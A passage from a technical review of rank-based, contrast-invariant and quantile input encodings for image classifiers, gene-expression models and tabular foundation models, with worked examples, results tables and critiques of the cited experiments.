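Local comparisons are as sensitive to ties as whole-image ranks are. In the example, the bottom neighbour ties with the centre, and darkening it by one grey level changes the code to 11010110. In a clear sky, noise determines most of the bits, and since a bit doesn't record the size of a difference, the sky's random codes look as strong as those from a building's edge. One remedy is to write a 1 only if the difference exceeds a threshold. But lowering the contrast can then push a real difference below the threshold, so the code is no longer invariant to gain.

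Pixel comparisons can also fail on colour photographs, because software often converts them to greyscale first, and a gamma change to the three channels can alter the order of the greys. Suppose grey is the average of red, green and blue. A reddish pixel (0.64, 0.04, 0.04) has an average of 0.24, and a duller one (0.25, 0.25, 0.16) has an average of 0.22. A gamma change that takes the square root of each channel turns them into (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), with averages of 0.40 and 0.47, so the second pixel is now the brighter one. Computing the codes separately for each channel avoids this, but loses comparisons between colours.

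### Networks that work on order

Rank-order coding comes from neuroscience. Yilmaz describes it as encoding the strength of a stimulus in the order in which neurons fire, rather than in their firing rates. A neuron with a stronger input fires sooner, so the next layer can respond to the order of arrival without measuring any strengths. In a typical computer model, the first signal gets full weight and each later one gets less, for example 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If each neuron receives one pixel, applying any strictly increasing function to the pixel values leaves the result unchanged.

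The guarantee no longer holds if filters come before the ranking. On the four-pixel image, the edge filter (−1, +1) responds most strongly at the bright end, but after a gamma change with an exponent of 0.5, its three outputs are equal. A gain or an offset preserves the order of the filter's outputs, but some other monotonic transformations do not.

Yilmaz's ArrowFlow system has this limitation. Each of its layers stores a set of learned orderings and compares the input's order with each of them. The distance between two orderings is the total number of places the items would have to move. For example, A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D are 2 apart, because A and B must each move one place. The layer then ranks its stored orderings from nearest to farthest and passes that ranking on. Training rearranges the stored orderings instead of following derivatives.

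ArrowFlow first standardises the input, mixes its values by random projection, and ranks the mixtures. Suppose one mixture adds the darkest and brightest of the four pixels, giving 0.68, and another adds the two in between, giving 0.52. Applying a gamma change with an exponent of 0.25 to the pixels changes these sums to about 1.34 and 1.41, so their order reverses even though the pixels stay in the same order. ArrowFlow's layers are therefore invariant to increasing changes of the mixtures, but the whole system isn't invariant to increasing changes of the pixels.

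Yilmaz tested ArrowFlow on small tables of measurements, preference rankings, gene-expression data and the MNIST digits. A nearest-neighbour method using the same rankings made 2.5 to 12.5 times as many errors, so the learned layers improved accuracy. On MNIST, after a further step that compressed the images, ArrowFlow misread 9.1 percent of the digits. A shallow convolutional network misread 1.4 percent in *A Trainable Monogenic ConvNet Layer Robust in Front of Large Contrast Changes* (Moya-Sánchez, Sánchez and colleagues, 2021). Yilmaz presents ArrowFlow as proof that a network of rankings can work, and doesn't claim that it beats ordinary networks.

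*Supervised Hebbian learning in Deep Counterstream Associative Networks* (Knoblauch, 2026) describes a way to rank pixels directly. Some models of the brain need inputs that are only 0 or 1, so the software sorts the pixels and sets, for example, the brightest quarter to 1. Knoblauch notes that multiplying every pixel by a positive factor doesn't change the result. Applying any other strictly increasing function doesn't change it either. Every image also produces the same number of ones, which helps this kind of network store patterns. But if the cut-off falls among identical pixels, such as the black background that makes up most of an MNIST image, the software must choose among them arbitrarily.

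In the MNIST experiments, though, Knoblauch set pixels to 1 if their value was at least 150 out of 255. The best network reached 94.4 percent accuracy. This fixed threshold is very sensitive to brightness, since halving every value would leave none above 127 and make every digit blank, whereas the rank-based version would still mark the same pixels.

Neither ArrowFlow nor Knoblauch's network learned from the ranked pixels of photographs, so their results show very little about how a large image classifier would perform on rank input. Better-controlled comparisons exist for inputs that keep more information than the order of pixel values, but these inputs provide a weaker guarantee of robustness.

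### Edges with no brighter side

An ordinary first-layer filter responds to an edge only when a particular side is brighter. If a patch that is dark on the left and light on the right gives a positive output, the reversed patch pushes the output towards negative values, which a ReLU sets to zero. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) showed this with 5 by 5 patches that contained either a diagonal edge between random colours or random noise. After 1,000 training steps, a single ordinary unit told the two kinds of patch apart 50.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Three filters followed by a second layer reached 99.9 percent.

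Le and Kayal also checked whether a network learns such edge detectors from photographs. In a trained VGG-16, no unit in the first two layers separated edges from noise more than 63 percent of the time. In the third layer, the best units did so 87 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the angle of the edge.

Their remedy was a new kind of first-layer unit, with the output

Σ α_c |w·(p_c − mean(p_c))| + bias,

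where p_c is the patch in colour channel c, w is a set of weights that all the channels share, and α_c is a positive weight for the channel. Subtracting the patch's mean removes any offset. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the edge. For example, with w = (−1, +1) and a single channel, the pair (0.36, 0.64) gives 0.28, and so does its negative, (0.64, 0.36). A gain still multiplies the result, and a gamma change still alters it. These units are therefore exactly invariant to one order-reversing transformation, but not to most monotonic ones.

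The next table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs, for networks with and without these units. The augmented networks also trained on images with randomly shifted colours. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset and training | First layer | Unaltered images | Negatives | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 82.8 | 32.7 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Edge units | 77.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
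| CIFAR-10, augmented | Ordinary | 82.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | Edge units | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 52.4 | 11.6 | 31.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Edge units | 44.1 | 42.5 | 33.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, augmented | Ordinary | 48.6 | 19.7 | 46.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, augmented | Edge units | 42.3 | 41.6 | 41.2 |

The edge units worked best on negatives, which they are designed to cancel. Training on colour-shifted images improved robustness to colour shifts much more than changing the first layer did. Doing both made the ordinary CIFAR-10 network almost completely robust but lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by 10.1 points, perhaps because colour is more useful for telling 200 classes apart. Le and Kayal suggest two other reasons for the lower accuracy. The ordinary networks may have relied on misleading colour cues in the datasets,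 and researchers have tuned the later layers for years to work with an ordinary first layer.

Le and Kayal report that turning a CIFAR-10 image into its negative changed the edge units' outputs by only about one part in ten million. A change that small shouldn't lower accuracy by 1.2 points, yet accuracy fell by that much without augmentation. On Tiny ImageNet the outputs changed by about 30 percent, and Le and Kayal don't explain why.

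The experiment shows that a network can still classify most of the same images without their absolute colours or the direction of their edges. It didn't test changes in brightness, contrast or gamma.

### Replacing brightness with phase

Moya-Sánchez and colleagues built a first layer, M6, that handles both gain and offset. Its first filter passes patterns of a certain size and removes the average brightness, which eliminates an offset. Two more filters produce images that respond to changes in the horizontal and vertical directions. At each pixel, the layer calculates two angles from ratios of the three filters' outputs. One angle, the local phase, shows whether the pixel lies on something more like a line or an edge. The other gives the direction of that line or edge.

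A gain multiplies all three values by the same factor, so it cancels from the ratios. A gamma change doesn't cancel, because it alters the shape of the brightness pattern as well as its height. In flat areas, the layer divides one value near zero by another, so noise determines the angles. M6 also averages the three colour channels first, which discards colour.

The researchers compared M6 with an ordinary first layer in networks of three depths, using MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, CIFAR-10, and photographs of dogs and cats. They changed the images in three ways. Two of the changes were monotonic: one squeezed the values into a narrower range, and the other reduced contrast around the mean. The third added uneven haze. Each change had four strengths, including none, and they trained each network at one strength and tested it at all four.

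The ordinary networks could fail completely. A shallow one trained on unaltered MNIST digits scored 98.6 percent on unaltered digits, 95.3 percent when the pixel values were squeezed into the range from 0.3 to 1, 22.5 percent for 0.7 to 1, and 8.9 percent for 0.9 to 1. Always giving the same answer would score about 10 percent. In every comparison, accuracy varied less with the strength of the change for the networks with M6. The ordinary layer nevertheless had the highest peak accuracy in 17 of 26 comparisons, against six for M6, and usually reached that peak when the training and test images had the same change. M6 lengthened training by 7 percent and testing by 26 percent, and needed five times as much memory.

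These results support M6 less than they appear to. Squeezing values into a range and reducing contrast around the mean both amount to a gain and an offset. Standardising each image would therefore have made the inputs at all four strengths identical apart from rounding, with no special layer. Moya-Sánchez and colleagues only divided the pixel values by 255 and used no augmentation. M6 could show an advantage over standardisation only on haze, where the change varies across the image.

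### Contrast maps and street scenes at night

A simpler local method subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original. The result is close to zero in flat areas and large near edges. In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) blurred each image five times in a row and subtracted the average of the five results. They used three versions of this input, computed from greyscale, from the original colour channels, and from channels that contrast red with green and blue with yellow.

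The method is linear, and the input it gives the network is exactly invariant only to offsets. Suppose a single blur averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours. For the second pixel of the four-pixel image, the difference is 0.16 − 0.187 = −0.027. An offset doesn't change this difference, but halving the contrast halves it, and a gamma change with an exponent of 0.5 makes it 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Any further robustness has to come from what the network learns.

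The networks in this experiment label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. The researchers trained them on daytime pictures from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, and tested them on other collections with night, fog, rain and snow. For each class, the score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The scores are averaged over the classes and given as a percentage, so 100 is perfect.

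In daylight, the greyscale version of DeepLabv3+, a widely used convolutional network, scored almost as well as the version given ordinary colour input (66.5 against 66.7). At night it did much better than the colour version, scoring 18.4 against 7.6 on scenes from Zurich and 19.8 against 8.0 on a second set. It also labelled 55 percent of pixels in the Zurich scenes correctly, compared with 30 percent for the colour version. Despite these large improvements, the network still performed poorly at night.

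The results are less favourable when averaged over all the bad conditions in the second collection, ACDC. The table gives the best of the three contrast inputs for each network.

| Network | Ordinary colour input | Best contrast input |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| UPerNet | 25.7 | 29.2 |
| Mask2Former | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| SegFormer | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| InternImage | 72.0 | 68.4 |

In Stracke and colleagues' results, SegFormer and InternImage did better with ordinary images than with contrast inputs in both fog and snow. This contradicts their statement that the contrast inputs helped in those conditions across the architectures. InternImage, by far the best network of the five, lost 3.6 points on average even with the most favourable contrast input.

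There are at least two plausible reasons. Stronger networks may already have learned to handle changes in lighting, so the new input only takes information away. Or the problem may be pretraining, since all five networks started from weights that had presumably adapted to ordinary images, and the later training on contrast maps may not have been long enough to undo this. Training each network from random weights, separately on each kind of input, would help distinguish between these explanations.

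The researchers also tested how much of the contrast map the networks needed by setting the values closest to zero to exactly zero. When they removed 70 percent of the values, DeepLabv3+'s daylight score fell from 66.6 to 62.9 with the version that contrasts colours, and from 66.5 to 54.8 with the greyscale version. With ordinary images, it fell from 66.7 to 16.1. The faint differences in flat areas therefore contribute fairly little to this task. Ranking strengthens these differences, which is an argument against using ranks for street scenes.

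### Logarithms of the camera's own measurements

Maxwell, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Log RGB Images Provide Invariance to Intensity and Color Balance Variation*, trained one network architecture on the same photographs, changing only the file format. The photographs were supplied as JPEG files, as linear values proportional to the light, and as logarithms of those linear values. The linear and logarithmic networks both classified images better than the JPEG network and were more robust to changes in intensity and colour balance. The logarithmic network was invariant to these changes even though its training images did not contain them, while the JPEG network's performance dropped severely.

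Logarithms partly explain this result. Brighter light multiplies all three linear channels by the same factor, and a different lamp colour multiplies each by roughly its own factor. Logarithms turn these factors into offsets, which a first-layer filter cancels only if its weights sum to zero within each colour channel. The network therefore learned the invariance that Maxwell and colleagues observed, and the logarithmic input made it easy to learn.

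Clipping, compression and the mixing of colour channels inside the camera prevent this, but a gamma curve alone wouldn't, because it only rescales the logarithms. The approach therefore works best with raw sensor data, which most image collections don't include. It also amplifies noise in dark areas, since the step from 1 to 2 units of light is as large on a logarithmic scale as the step from 100 to 200.

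The next table compares the exact effect of each change on the different inputs, ignoring rounding, flat regions and the image border.

| Input | Gain | Offset | Gamma | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image ranks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reverses the ranks |
| Census codes | No effect | No effect | No effect | Flips every bit except for ties |
| M6 phase | No effect | No effect | Changes it | Changes it |
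| Contrast map | Scales it | No effect | Changes it | Flips its signs |
| Edge units | Scales the output before the bias | No effect | Changes it | No effect |
| Logarithms | Adds a constant | Changes them | Scales them | Changes them |

### Whether the guarantee is worth its cost

A guarantee that comes from the input has an advantage over training on altered images because it covers settings that nobody thought to include in the training. If two photographs have identical ranks, no later layer can produce different outputs for them, however large or badly trained the network is. But the guarantee covers nothing outside its family of transformations. For example, the network with edge units reached 76.3 percent accuracy on negatives, which it had never trained on, but 73.2 percent on shifted colours, where ordinary augmentation reached 80.5 percent.

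How much a network loses when ranks replace absolute intensity depends on the task. In the experiment by Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy, the class depended on the brightness of a grey circle. On a plain black background, dim and bright circles of the same size would have the same ranks, so no network given only ranks could tell them apart. But their images also contained small squares of random brightness. A brighter circle would outrank more of these squares, so a network given ranks could still roughly estimate the circle's brightness. Photographs often provide similar clues, such as a lamp or a patch of sky, but a close-up of a single object may not.

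Limiting the amplified noise weakens the guarantee of invariance to monotonic transformations. A common variant of histogram equalisation caps the count at each grey level before adding up the counts, and spreads the excess evenly over all the levels. This stops a large flat area from taking up most of the output range. But the result then depends on the grey levels in the original image as well as their order, so equalisation no longer cancels a gamma change exactly.

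Pretrained models are probably the biggest practical obstacle. Results from Saxena and colleagues on vision-language models suggest that equalising the input of an existing model can do more harm than the lighting it is supposed to correct, unless the model also trains on equalised images. An engineer could preserve the brightness information by giving the model both the original picture and the ranks. But the model could then rely on the original values, and its answers could change with the lighting again.

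Standardising each image guarantees invariance to changes of gain and offset, as ranking does, but also keeps the relative sizes of the steps in brightness. Ranking is only worth considering if the tone curve is unknown or varies between images. An experiment could show whether ranking helps by training the same large network separately on ordinary, standardised and ranked versions of the same photographs, then testing all three trained networks on tone curves that were not used in training.

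## Ranks and quantiles in gene-expression and tabular models

Ranking the values within a row of a table removes the effect of an increasing function applied to that row, and the same is true of columns. In the earlier example, a new laboratory method stretched one gene's readings, so the values needed to be ranked within that gene's column.

A gene-expression table usually has one row per tissue sample or cell and one column per gene. Each value is the amount of RNA the laboratory found from that gene, which indicates how active the gene is. If the equipment reads one sample more thoroughly than the rest, roughly the same increasing function applies to every value in that row. In an ordinary table, such as a list of house sales, each column has its own unit. Converting floor area to square feet or replacing prices with their logarithms applies an increasing function to one column and leaves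 the others unchanged.

Suppose three patients have readings of (2, 5, 9), (3, 4, 8) and (6, 1, 7) for three genes. The table uses the second patient as an example.

| Change | Second patient's values | Ranks within the row | Ranks within each column |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Square all of this patient's values | 9, 16, 64 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Multiply the first gene by ten for all patients | 30, 4, 8 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

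If both changes in the table happen at once, neither ranking restores the original result.

### Comparing two genes in one sample

The simplest classifier based on row ranks makes a single comparison. Geman, d'Avignon and colleagues (2004), in *Classifying Gene Expression Profiles from Pairwise mRNA Comparisons*, introduced the top-scoring-pair classifier for studies with tens of samples and thousands of genes. It chooses between two classes, such as tumour and healthy tissue, as follows:

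1. Rank the genes within each training sample.
2. For every pair of genes i and j, find how often gene i ranks below gene j in each class.
3. Score the pair by the difference, |P(Rᵢ < Rⱼ | class 1) − P(Rᵢ < Rⱼ | class 2)|, where R is a gene's rank.
4. Keep the pair with the highest score. Give a new sample the class in which its order of the two genes is more common.

If gene i ranks below gene j in 45 of 50 tumours and in 5 of 50 healthy samples, the score is the difference between the two fractions, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the classifier labels any new sample with that order a tumour. Applying the same increasing function to both genes' expression values preserves their order, so the label doesn't change.

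Geman and colleagues report that their classifier was as accurate on standard cancer data as earlier methods that used considerably more genes. The review *Applications of gene pair methods in clinical research* lists the tasks as predicting lymph-node status in breast cancer, separating subtypes of leukaemia, and telling prostate cancer patients from healthy people.

A search over ten thousand genes covers about 50 million pairs, so some will look good by chance. With ten samples in each class, about 95 pairs would separate the classes perfectly even if both orders were equally likely for every pair in each sample. A high score on the training samples is therefore weak evidence until the pair has also worked on other samples.

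The method is convenient in a clinic because it needs only two measurements. *The top-scoring 'N' algorithm* points out that a classifier that depends on normalised values may require the laboratory to measure additional genes just for normalisation.

But the order of the two genes' expression values is guaranteed to stay the same only if both values go through the same increasing function. A microarray, an older device for measuring expression, detects each gene with its own probe, and probes can differ in sensitivity. *Two-transcript gene expression classifiers in the diagnosis and prognosis of human diseases* treats even two probes for the same gene as unrelated measurements. If a new device has a more sensitive probe for one of the genes, the order can reverse even though the patient hasn't changed.

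### Geneformer's rank value encoding

Geneformer is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It reads each cell as an ordered list of gene names, without their expression values. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained its newer versions on about 104 million human cells by hiding 15 percent of the genes in each list and having the network predict them.

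The input code for Geneformer builds the list in four steps:

1. Divide each gene's count by the cell's total count and multiply by 10,000.
2. Divide the result by the gene's median, a stored number calculated from the training cells in which the gene had a count above zero.
3. Drop the genes with a count of zero.
4. Sort the rest from highest to lowest, and cut the list off at a maximum length.

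The maximum was 2,048 genes in the original model, and Chen and colleagues raised it to 4,096.

Step 1 does not affect the order of the genes, because it multiplies every gene's value in the cell by the same number. Step 2 divides each value by that gene's median, which moves a gene up the list if it is more active than it usually is. Without this step, housekeeping genes, which are highly active in nearly all cells, would come first in almost every list and would do little to distinguish cell types.

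The scaling also weakens the invariance. The table shows three genes from a cell with a total count of 10,000, so that step 1 changes nothing.

| Gene | Count | Median | Count / median | √Count / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (housekeeping) | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The list for this cell is B, C, A. Doubling every count to 2, 8 and 6 leaves the list unchanged. Taking the square root of every count changes the list to C, B, A, though the counts are still in the same order. Geneformer's encoding is therefore exactly invariant to multiplying every count by the same positive number, but not to every increasing function. Taking the square roots of the medians as well would restore the original list, since √x/√m = √(x/m), but the medians are fixed.

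Geneformer's sensitivity to transformations such as square roots and logarithms may matter little in practice. Sequencing a cell more deeply multiplies all its counts by roughly the same factor, and Geneformer takes raw counts as input, so its data should not be square-rooted or log-transformed beforehand.

Genes can be scaled without losing invariance if they are ranked first. The colorectal cancer model in *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score* ranks the genes within each patient, converts the ranks to positions on a bell curve, and then centres and scales each gene across patients. Applying the same increasing function to all of a patient's genes doesn't change their ranks, so it doesn't change the scaled values either. According to the paper, this representation made it possible to train the model on sequencing counts and then apply it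 to two microarray platforms.

### Comparisons of ranks, bins and raw values

Many other single-cell models give the network each gene's name and a bin, which is a coarse level of expression. According to *GeneMamba* (2025), scBERT divides the range of values into intervals of equal width, while scGPT adjusts the intervals for each cell so that each interval holds an equal share of the cell's expressed genes.

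The second kind of bin is a coarse rank. If a cell expresses 2,000 genes and there are 50 bins, the 40 most active genes share the top bin. Ties aside, applying an increasing function to all of the cell's expression values moves the bin edges but leaves each gene in the same bin. scGPT's input is therefore about as invariant to such functions as a plain ranking, and more invariant than Geneformer's.

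In *When Task-Specific Learning Outperforms Transfer Learning*, Sadalski compared encodings directly by training the same transformer design from scratch on 10 million cells with different encodings. He then tested how well the resulting models separated cell types in 26 tissue datasets, measured by macro F1. Each cell type gets a score combining the share of the model's predictions for it that were right and the share of its cells the model found. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across cell types, and a perfect score is 1.

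| Encoding of expression | Gene vectors learned in training | Gene vectors from a protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Soft bins (a weighted mix of bins) | 0.860 | 0.400 |
| Raw (a continuous value) | 0.823 | 0.365 |
| Logarithmic bins | 0.755 | 0.547 |
| Hard bins | 0.268 | 0.388 |

Raw values did far better than hard bins in the first column and slightly worse in the second, so the best encoding depends on how the model represents the genes. Sadalski attributes the weakness of hard bins to the information they lose at their boundaries. But logarithmic bins, which also round every value to a whole number, scored 0.755, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain the hard bins' 0.268. The "raw" values had already been normalised and log-transformed. He did not test ranks.

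Identifying cell types from familiar tissues may be too easy a test to distinguish between encodings. *Heimdall*, a toolkit for comparing ways to encode gene-expression data, found that the choice of encoding made little difference on data like the training data but a large one on new tissues, species and sets of measured genes. How the model represented each gene's identity and how it ordered the genes mattered most, and how it encoded expression levels added a further improvement. Sorting by expression is only one way to order genes, so this result is at best indirect support for ranks.

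The advantage of large models is in doubt. *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) reports that careful normalisation and linear methods matched or nearly matched the best results on several standard tests, and beat the large models on cell types and organisms missing from the training data. Ranks may well be a reasonable choice, but these experiments don't show that they are better than well-normalised values.

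### Why trees ignore an increasing map and networks do not

For ordinary tables, the effect of an increasing map depends heavily on the type of model. A decision tree classifies a row through a series of tests, such as whether a value is above 10. To choose a test, the training software sorts the rows by one column and looks for the cut that best separates the labels. Suppose the values 1, 4, 16 and 25 have the labels no, no, yes and yes. The best cut is between 4 and 16. After taking square roots, the values are 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the best cut, between 2 and 4, separates the same rows. The same reasoning applies to every later test, so an increasing map of a column doesn't change how the tree divides its training data.

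A monotonic transformation can still change which side of a decision tree's split a new row falls on, because software often puts the threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. If those values are 4 and 16, the threshold is 10, but after a square root they become 2 and 4, and the threshold is 3. A new value of 9.5 is below the first threshold, but its square root, about 3.08, is above the second. This can happen only when the new value falls between the two training values, and such gaps are usually narrow in a large table.

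A neural network multiplies the values by weights, so their size affects its training. Take the smallest possible network, which predicts wx from a single value x, and suppose its error on a training row is e. One training step with a step size of 0.1 changes w by −0.1ex, which changes the error to

(1 − 0.1x²)e.

If x is 1, each training step shrinks the error by a tenth. Multiplying the column by ten makes x equal to 10, and each step then multiplies the error by −9. A weight one tenth the size would give the same predictions as before, but training never reaches it.

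Standardising the column solves this problem but not the problem of extreme values. Incomes of 20, 40, 60 and 1,000 (in thousands) become −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73, which leaves the three ordinary incomes almost identical. A quantile transform replaces each value with its rank within the column, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and sometimes then spreads the ranks along a bell curve. The four incomes become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The ordinary incomes are then easy to tell apart, but the gap between 60 and 1,000 is no larger than the one between 40 and 60. According to Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, earlier research has found that scaling and ranking can smooth an irregular relationship for a neural network but can also discard information or make training harder.

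### Transformed columns in TabPFN and TabICL

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on a wide range of tables. They take a new table's labelled rows as part of their input and predict the labels of the other rows without updating their weights, so the runaway training step can't occur on the new table. Their robustness depends on whether the pretrained network and its built-in preprocessing can handle columns on an unfamiliar scale.

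Wu and colleagues tested this on 13 small tables of 748 to 1,538 rows. They applied 26 kinds of change, one at a time, to both the training and test rows, and compared the results with those for the unchanged table over 30 splits. Five of the changes rescaled numerical columns, and two sorted values into bins. The next table shows the average prediction error on one of the datasets, about noise from aircraft wings. Box–Cox is a power function whose exponent the software fits to the data.

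| Change to the columns | TabPFN v2 | TabPFN v3 | TabICL v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Standardisation | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Logarithm | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Square root | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Box–Cox | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Bins with equal numbers of rows | 2.18 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Bins of equal width | 3.59 | 3.53 | 3.58 |

The increasing maps changed the error by about 0.02 at most, much less than it varied between splits. Binning doubled or tripled the error. Across all the tables, the median effect of the numerical rescalings on the newest models was almost zero, while binning lowered macro F1 by about 0.9 points on classification tasks and raised the error by about 7 percent on regression tasks.

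Bins with equal numbers of rows are a coarse quantile transform. They keep the order of the values but create many ties, so the damage comes from the ties, not the new spacing. A full quantile transform creates no ties among the training values and was not one of the 26 changes, so the result is not evidence against it.

A median change near zero doesn't mean the models are invariant, as Wu and colleagues caution. On the Anneal dataset, taking logarithms of the inputs lowered the accuracy of the first TabPFN from 97.1 to 96.2 percent, and that of version 3 from 99.7 to 99.4 percent.

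It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from the networks themselves, because Wu and colleagues left each model's own preprocessing switched on. On the wing data, TabICL v2 had the same error to four decimal places with standardised columns as with the original ones, most likely because its preprocessing already removes gain and offset. TabPFN v3's error rose slightly, from 1.0082 to 1.0120, so it isn't exactly invariant even to changes in gain and offset. Separating the networks' contribution from that of the preprocessing would require running them with the preprocessing switched off.

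### Where ranks lose

Ranks within a row fail when the outcome depends on a change in magnitude that doesn't change the order. Cells with readings of (5, 20, 100) and (5, 20, 1,000) have identical ranks, even if the tenfold increase in the third gene indicates disease. A fourth gene with a steady reading of 300 would reveal the increase, because the third gene would rank below it in the first cell and above it in the second. A top-scoring pair can detect a change in magnitude this way, but there may be no such gene. *CellxPert* (2026) pairs each gene with one of 50 expression bins. Such bins preserve magnitude only if their edges are the same for every cell.

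Ranking a column does less harm. A large enough network could learn to undo the transform within the range of the training data, but not outside it. If the highest training income was 1,000, incomes of 2,000 and 5,000 both become 1, so the network can't tell them apart.

When a column has many zeros, a quantile transform can exaggerate the difference between zero and small positive values. If 80 percent of the column is zero, a transform that maps each value to the share of values below it sends zero to 0 and the smallest positive value to about 0.8. The gap between those two is then about four times the gap between the smallest positive value and the maximum.

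In single-cell data, most zeros are genes that the equipment did not detect, and some of those genes were active. *Foundation models in omics research*, a survey, presents these missed detections as a reason to use ranks, since relative patterns are more stable than absolute values. But missed detections remove some genes and leave others with the same activity, so they aren't a monotonic transformation, and ranking can't recover the missing genes. Chen and colleagues found that Geneformer's representations of cells shifted when they sequenced only the nuclei, a method that detects far fewer genes than sequencing whole cells. After further training on whole-cell data alone, the nuclei again grouped mainly by cell type.

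Geneformer's encoding has a related weakness with low counts. Many detected genes in a sparse cell have a count of exactly 1. Dividing each count by the gene's median then sorts these genes by their medians alone, so their relative order is the same in every cell, and only their presence in the list carries information.

The hardest problem is a change in the reference distribution between training and use. Suppose a model is trained on age quantiles at a clinic whose patients are evenly spread between 20 and 60, then used at a clinic whose patients are evenly spread between 50 and 90. With the old quantiles, everyone over 60 gets 1. With quantiles recalculated at the new clinic, a 70-year-old gets 0.5, the same as a 40-year-old at the old one. Recalculating is right if the new clinic only uses a different unit and wrong if its patients are different, and the column alone doesn't show which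 is true.

The colorectal cancer model recalculates each gene's mean and standard deviation in every new group of patients. A patient's score therefore depends on who else is in the group, and the method can't score one patient alone. Ranking genes within each sample avoids both problems. The classifier in *Machine learning-based single-sample molecular classifier for cancer grading* ranks a patient's genes against each other and passes the ranks to decision trees, whose thresholds are therefore positions in that ranking. But the ranks still depend on which genes are measured. If a laboratory measures 200 genes instead of 100, a gene in 50th place can move anywhere from 50th to 150th without any change in its activity.

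## Experiments that alter the training data

Augmentation changes the training examples but not the network's input format. If each photograph appears at many brightness levels, always with the same label, training corrects the errors a network makes by relying on absolute brightness. Unlike ranking, augmentation doesn't guarantee robustness, but it takes little extra work. In one experiment, it let five ImageNet classifiers keep more than 90 percent of their accuracy at 5 percent contrast.

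### The procedure

Each time a training image comes up, the software does the following:

1. Draw a random gain, offset or gamma exponent, or a random increasing curve.
2. Apply it to every pixel of the image.
3. Run the network on the altered image and adjust its weights towards the original label.
4. Optionally, also penalise the network if its output differs between the original and the altered image.

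With the optional penalty, training minimises

(error on g(x)) + λ‖f(g(x)) − f(x)‖²,

where f is the network's output, g is the random change, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Take the earlier network that scored a dog photograph 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and its darkened copy 0.6 and 0.4. Both labels are right, but the squared difference is 0.18, so the penalty still pushes the two outputs together. The label alone rewards robustness, while the penalty rewards invariance.

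The ranges in step 1 are a matter of judgement. *Factorizer* (2022), which describes a network for outlining structures in medical scans, draws gains from 0.7 to 1.3, offsets from −0.1 to 0.1 and gamma exponents from 0.7 to 1.5. It applies each with a probability of 0.15, so about 61 percent of the training examples receive none of the three. *Deep Learning for Breast MRI Style Transfer with Limited Training Data* (2023) uses a wider range of gains, from 0.41 to 2.41, and draws them as the tangent of a random angle between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. This makes doubling the contrast (a gain of 2 or more) exactly as likely as halving it (a gain of 0.5 or less), whereas a uniform draw from the same range would make doubling about five times as likely as halving.

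The order of the steps also matters. The breast MRI software rescales each image to the range from 0 to 255 after the random change. If it maps the image's own minimum and maximum to 0 and 255, it cancels any random gain and offset. Standardising each image after augmentation has the same effect, so a network trained this way can benefit only from gamma changes and other nonlinear changes.

### Random increasing curves

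A random curve covers tone changes that no single gamma exponent can produce. The simplest construction adds up positive steps:

1. Draw a few positive numbers, for example 1, 3, 4 and 2.
2. Divide them by their sum to get 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2.
3. Take running totals: 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. These are the new values for the old values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
4. Join the points with straight lines.

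Every step is positive, so every line segment rises. This curve turns the four-pixel image (0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64) into (0.016, 0.064, 0.232, 0.624). Setting a minimum step is sensible because a very small step would squeeze a quarter of the grey levels almost together, and 8-bit rounding would then merge them.

The running totals can also serve as the control points of a Bézier curve, a smooth curve shaped by a few points. *RAWild* (2026) fits such a curve to each colour channel of a camera's raw data, and notes that the curve never falls if its control points are in ascending order. This is because the curve's slope is proportional to a weighted average of the gaps between successive points, and no gap is negative.

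Medical researchers often use a different Bézier construction, from Zhou, Sodha and colleagues (2020), in *Models Genesis*. Each of its four points is a pair of an old value and a new one, and the curve is

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃, for t from 0 to 1.

With P₀ at (0, 0) and P₃ at (1, 1), the curve is increasing for any P₁ and P₂ in the square between them. Zhou and colleagues also reverse the end points to get decreasing curves, which turn the scan into a distorted negative. Their network learns to restore the original scan from the altered one rather than to ignore the change, because the intensities carry information about the organs.

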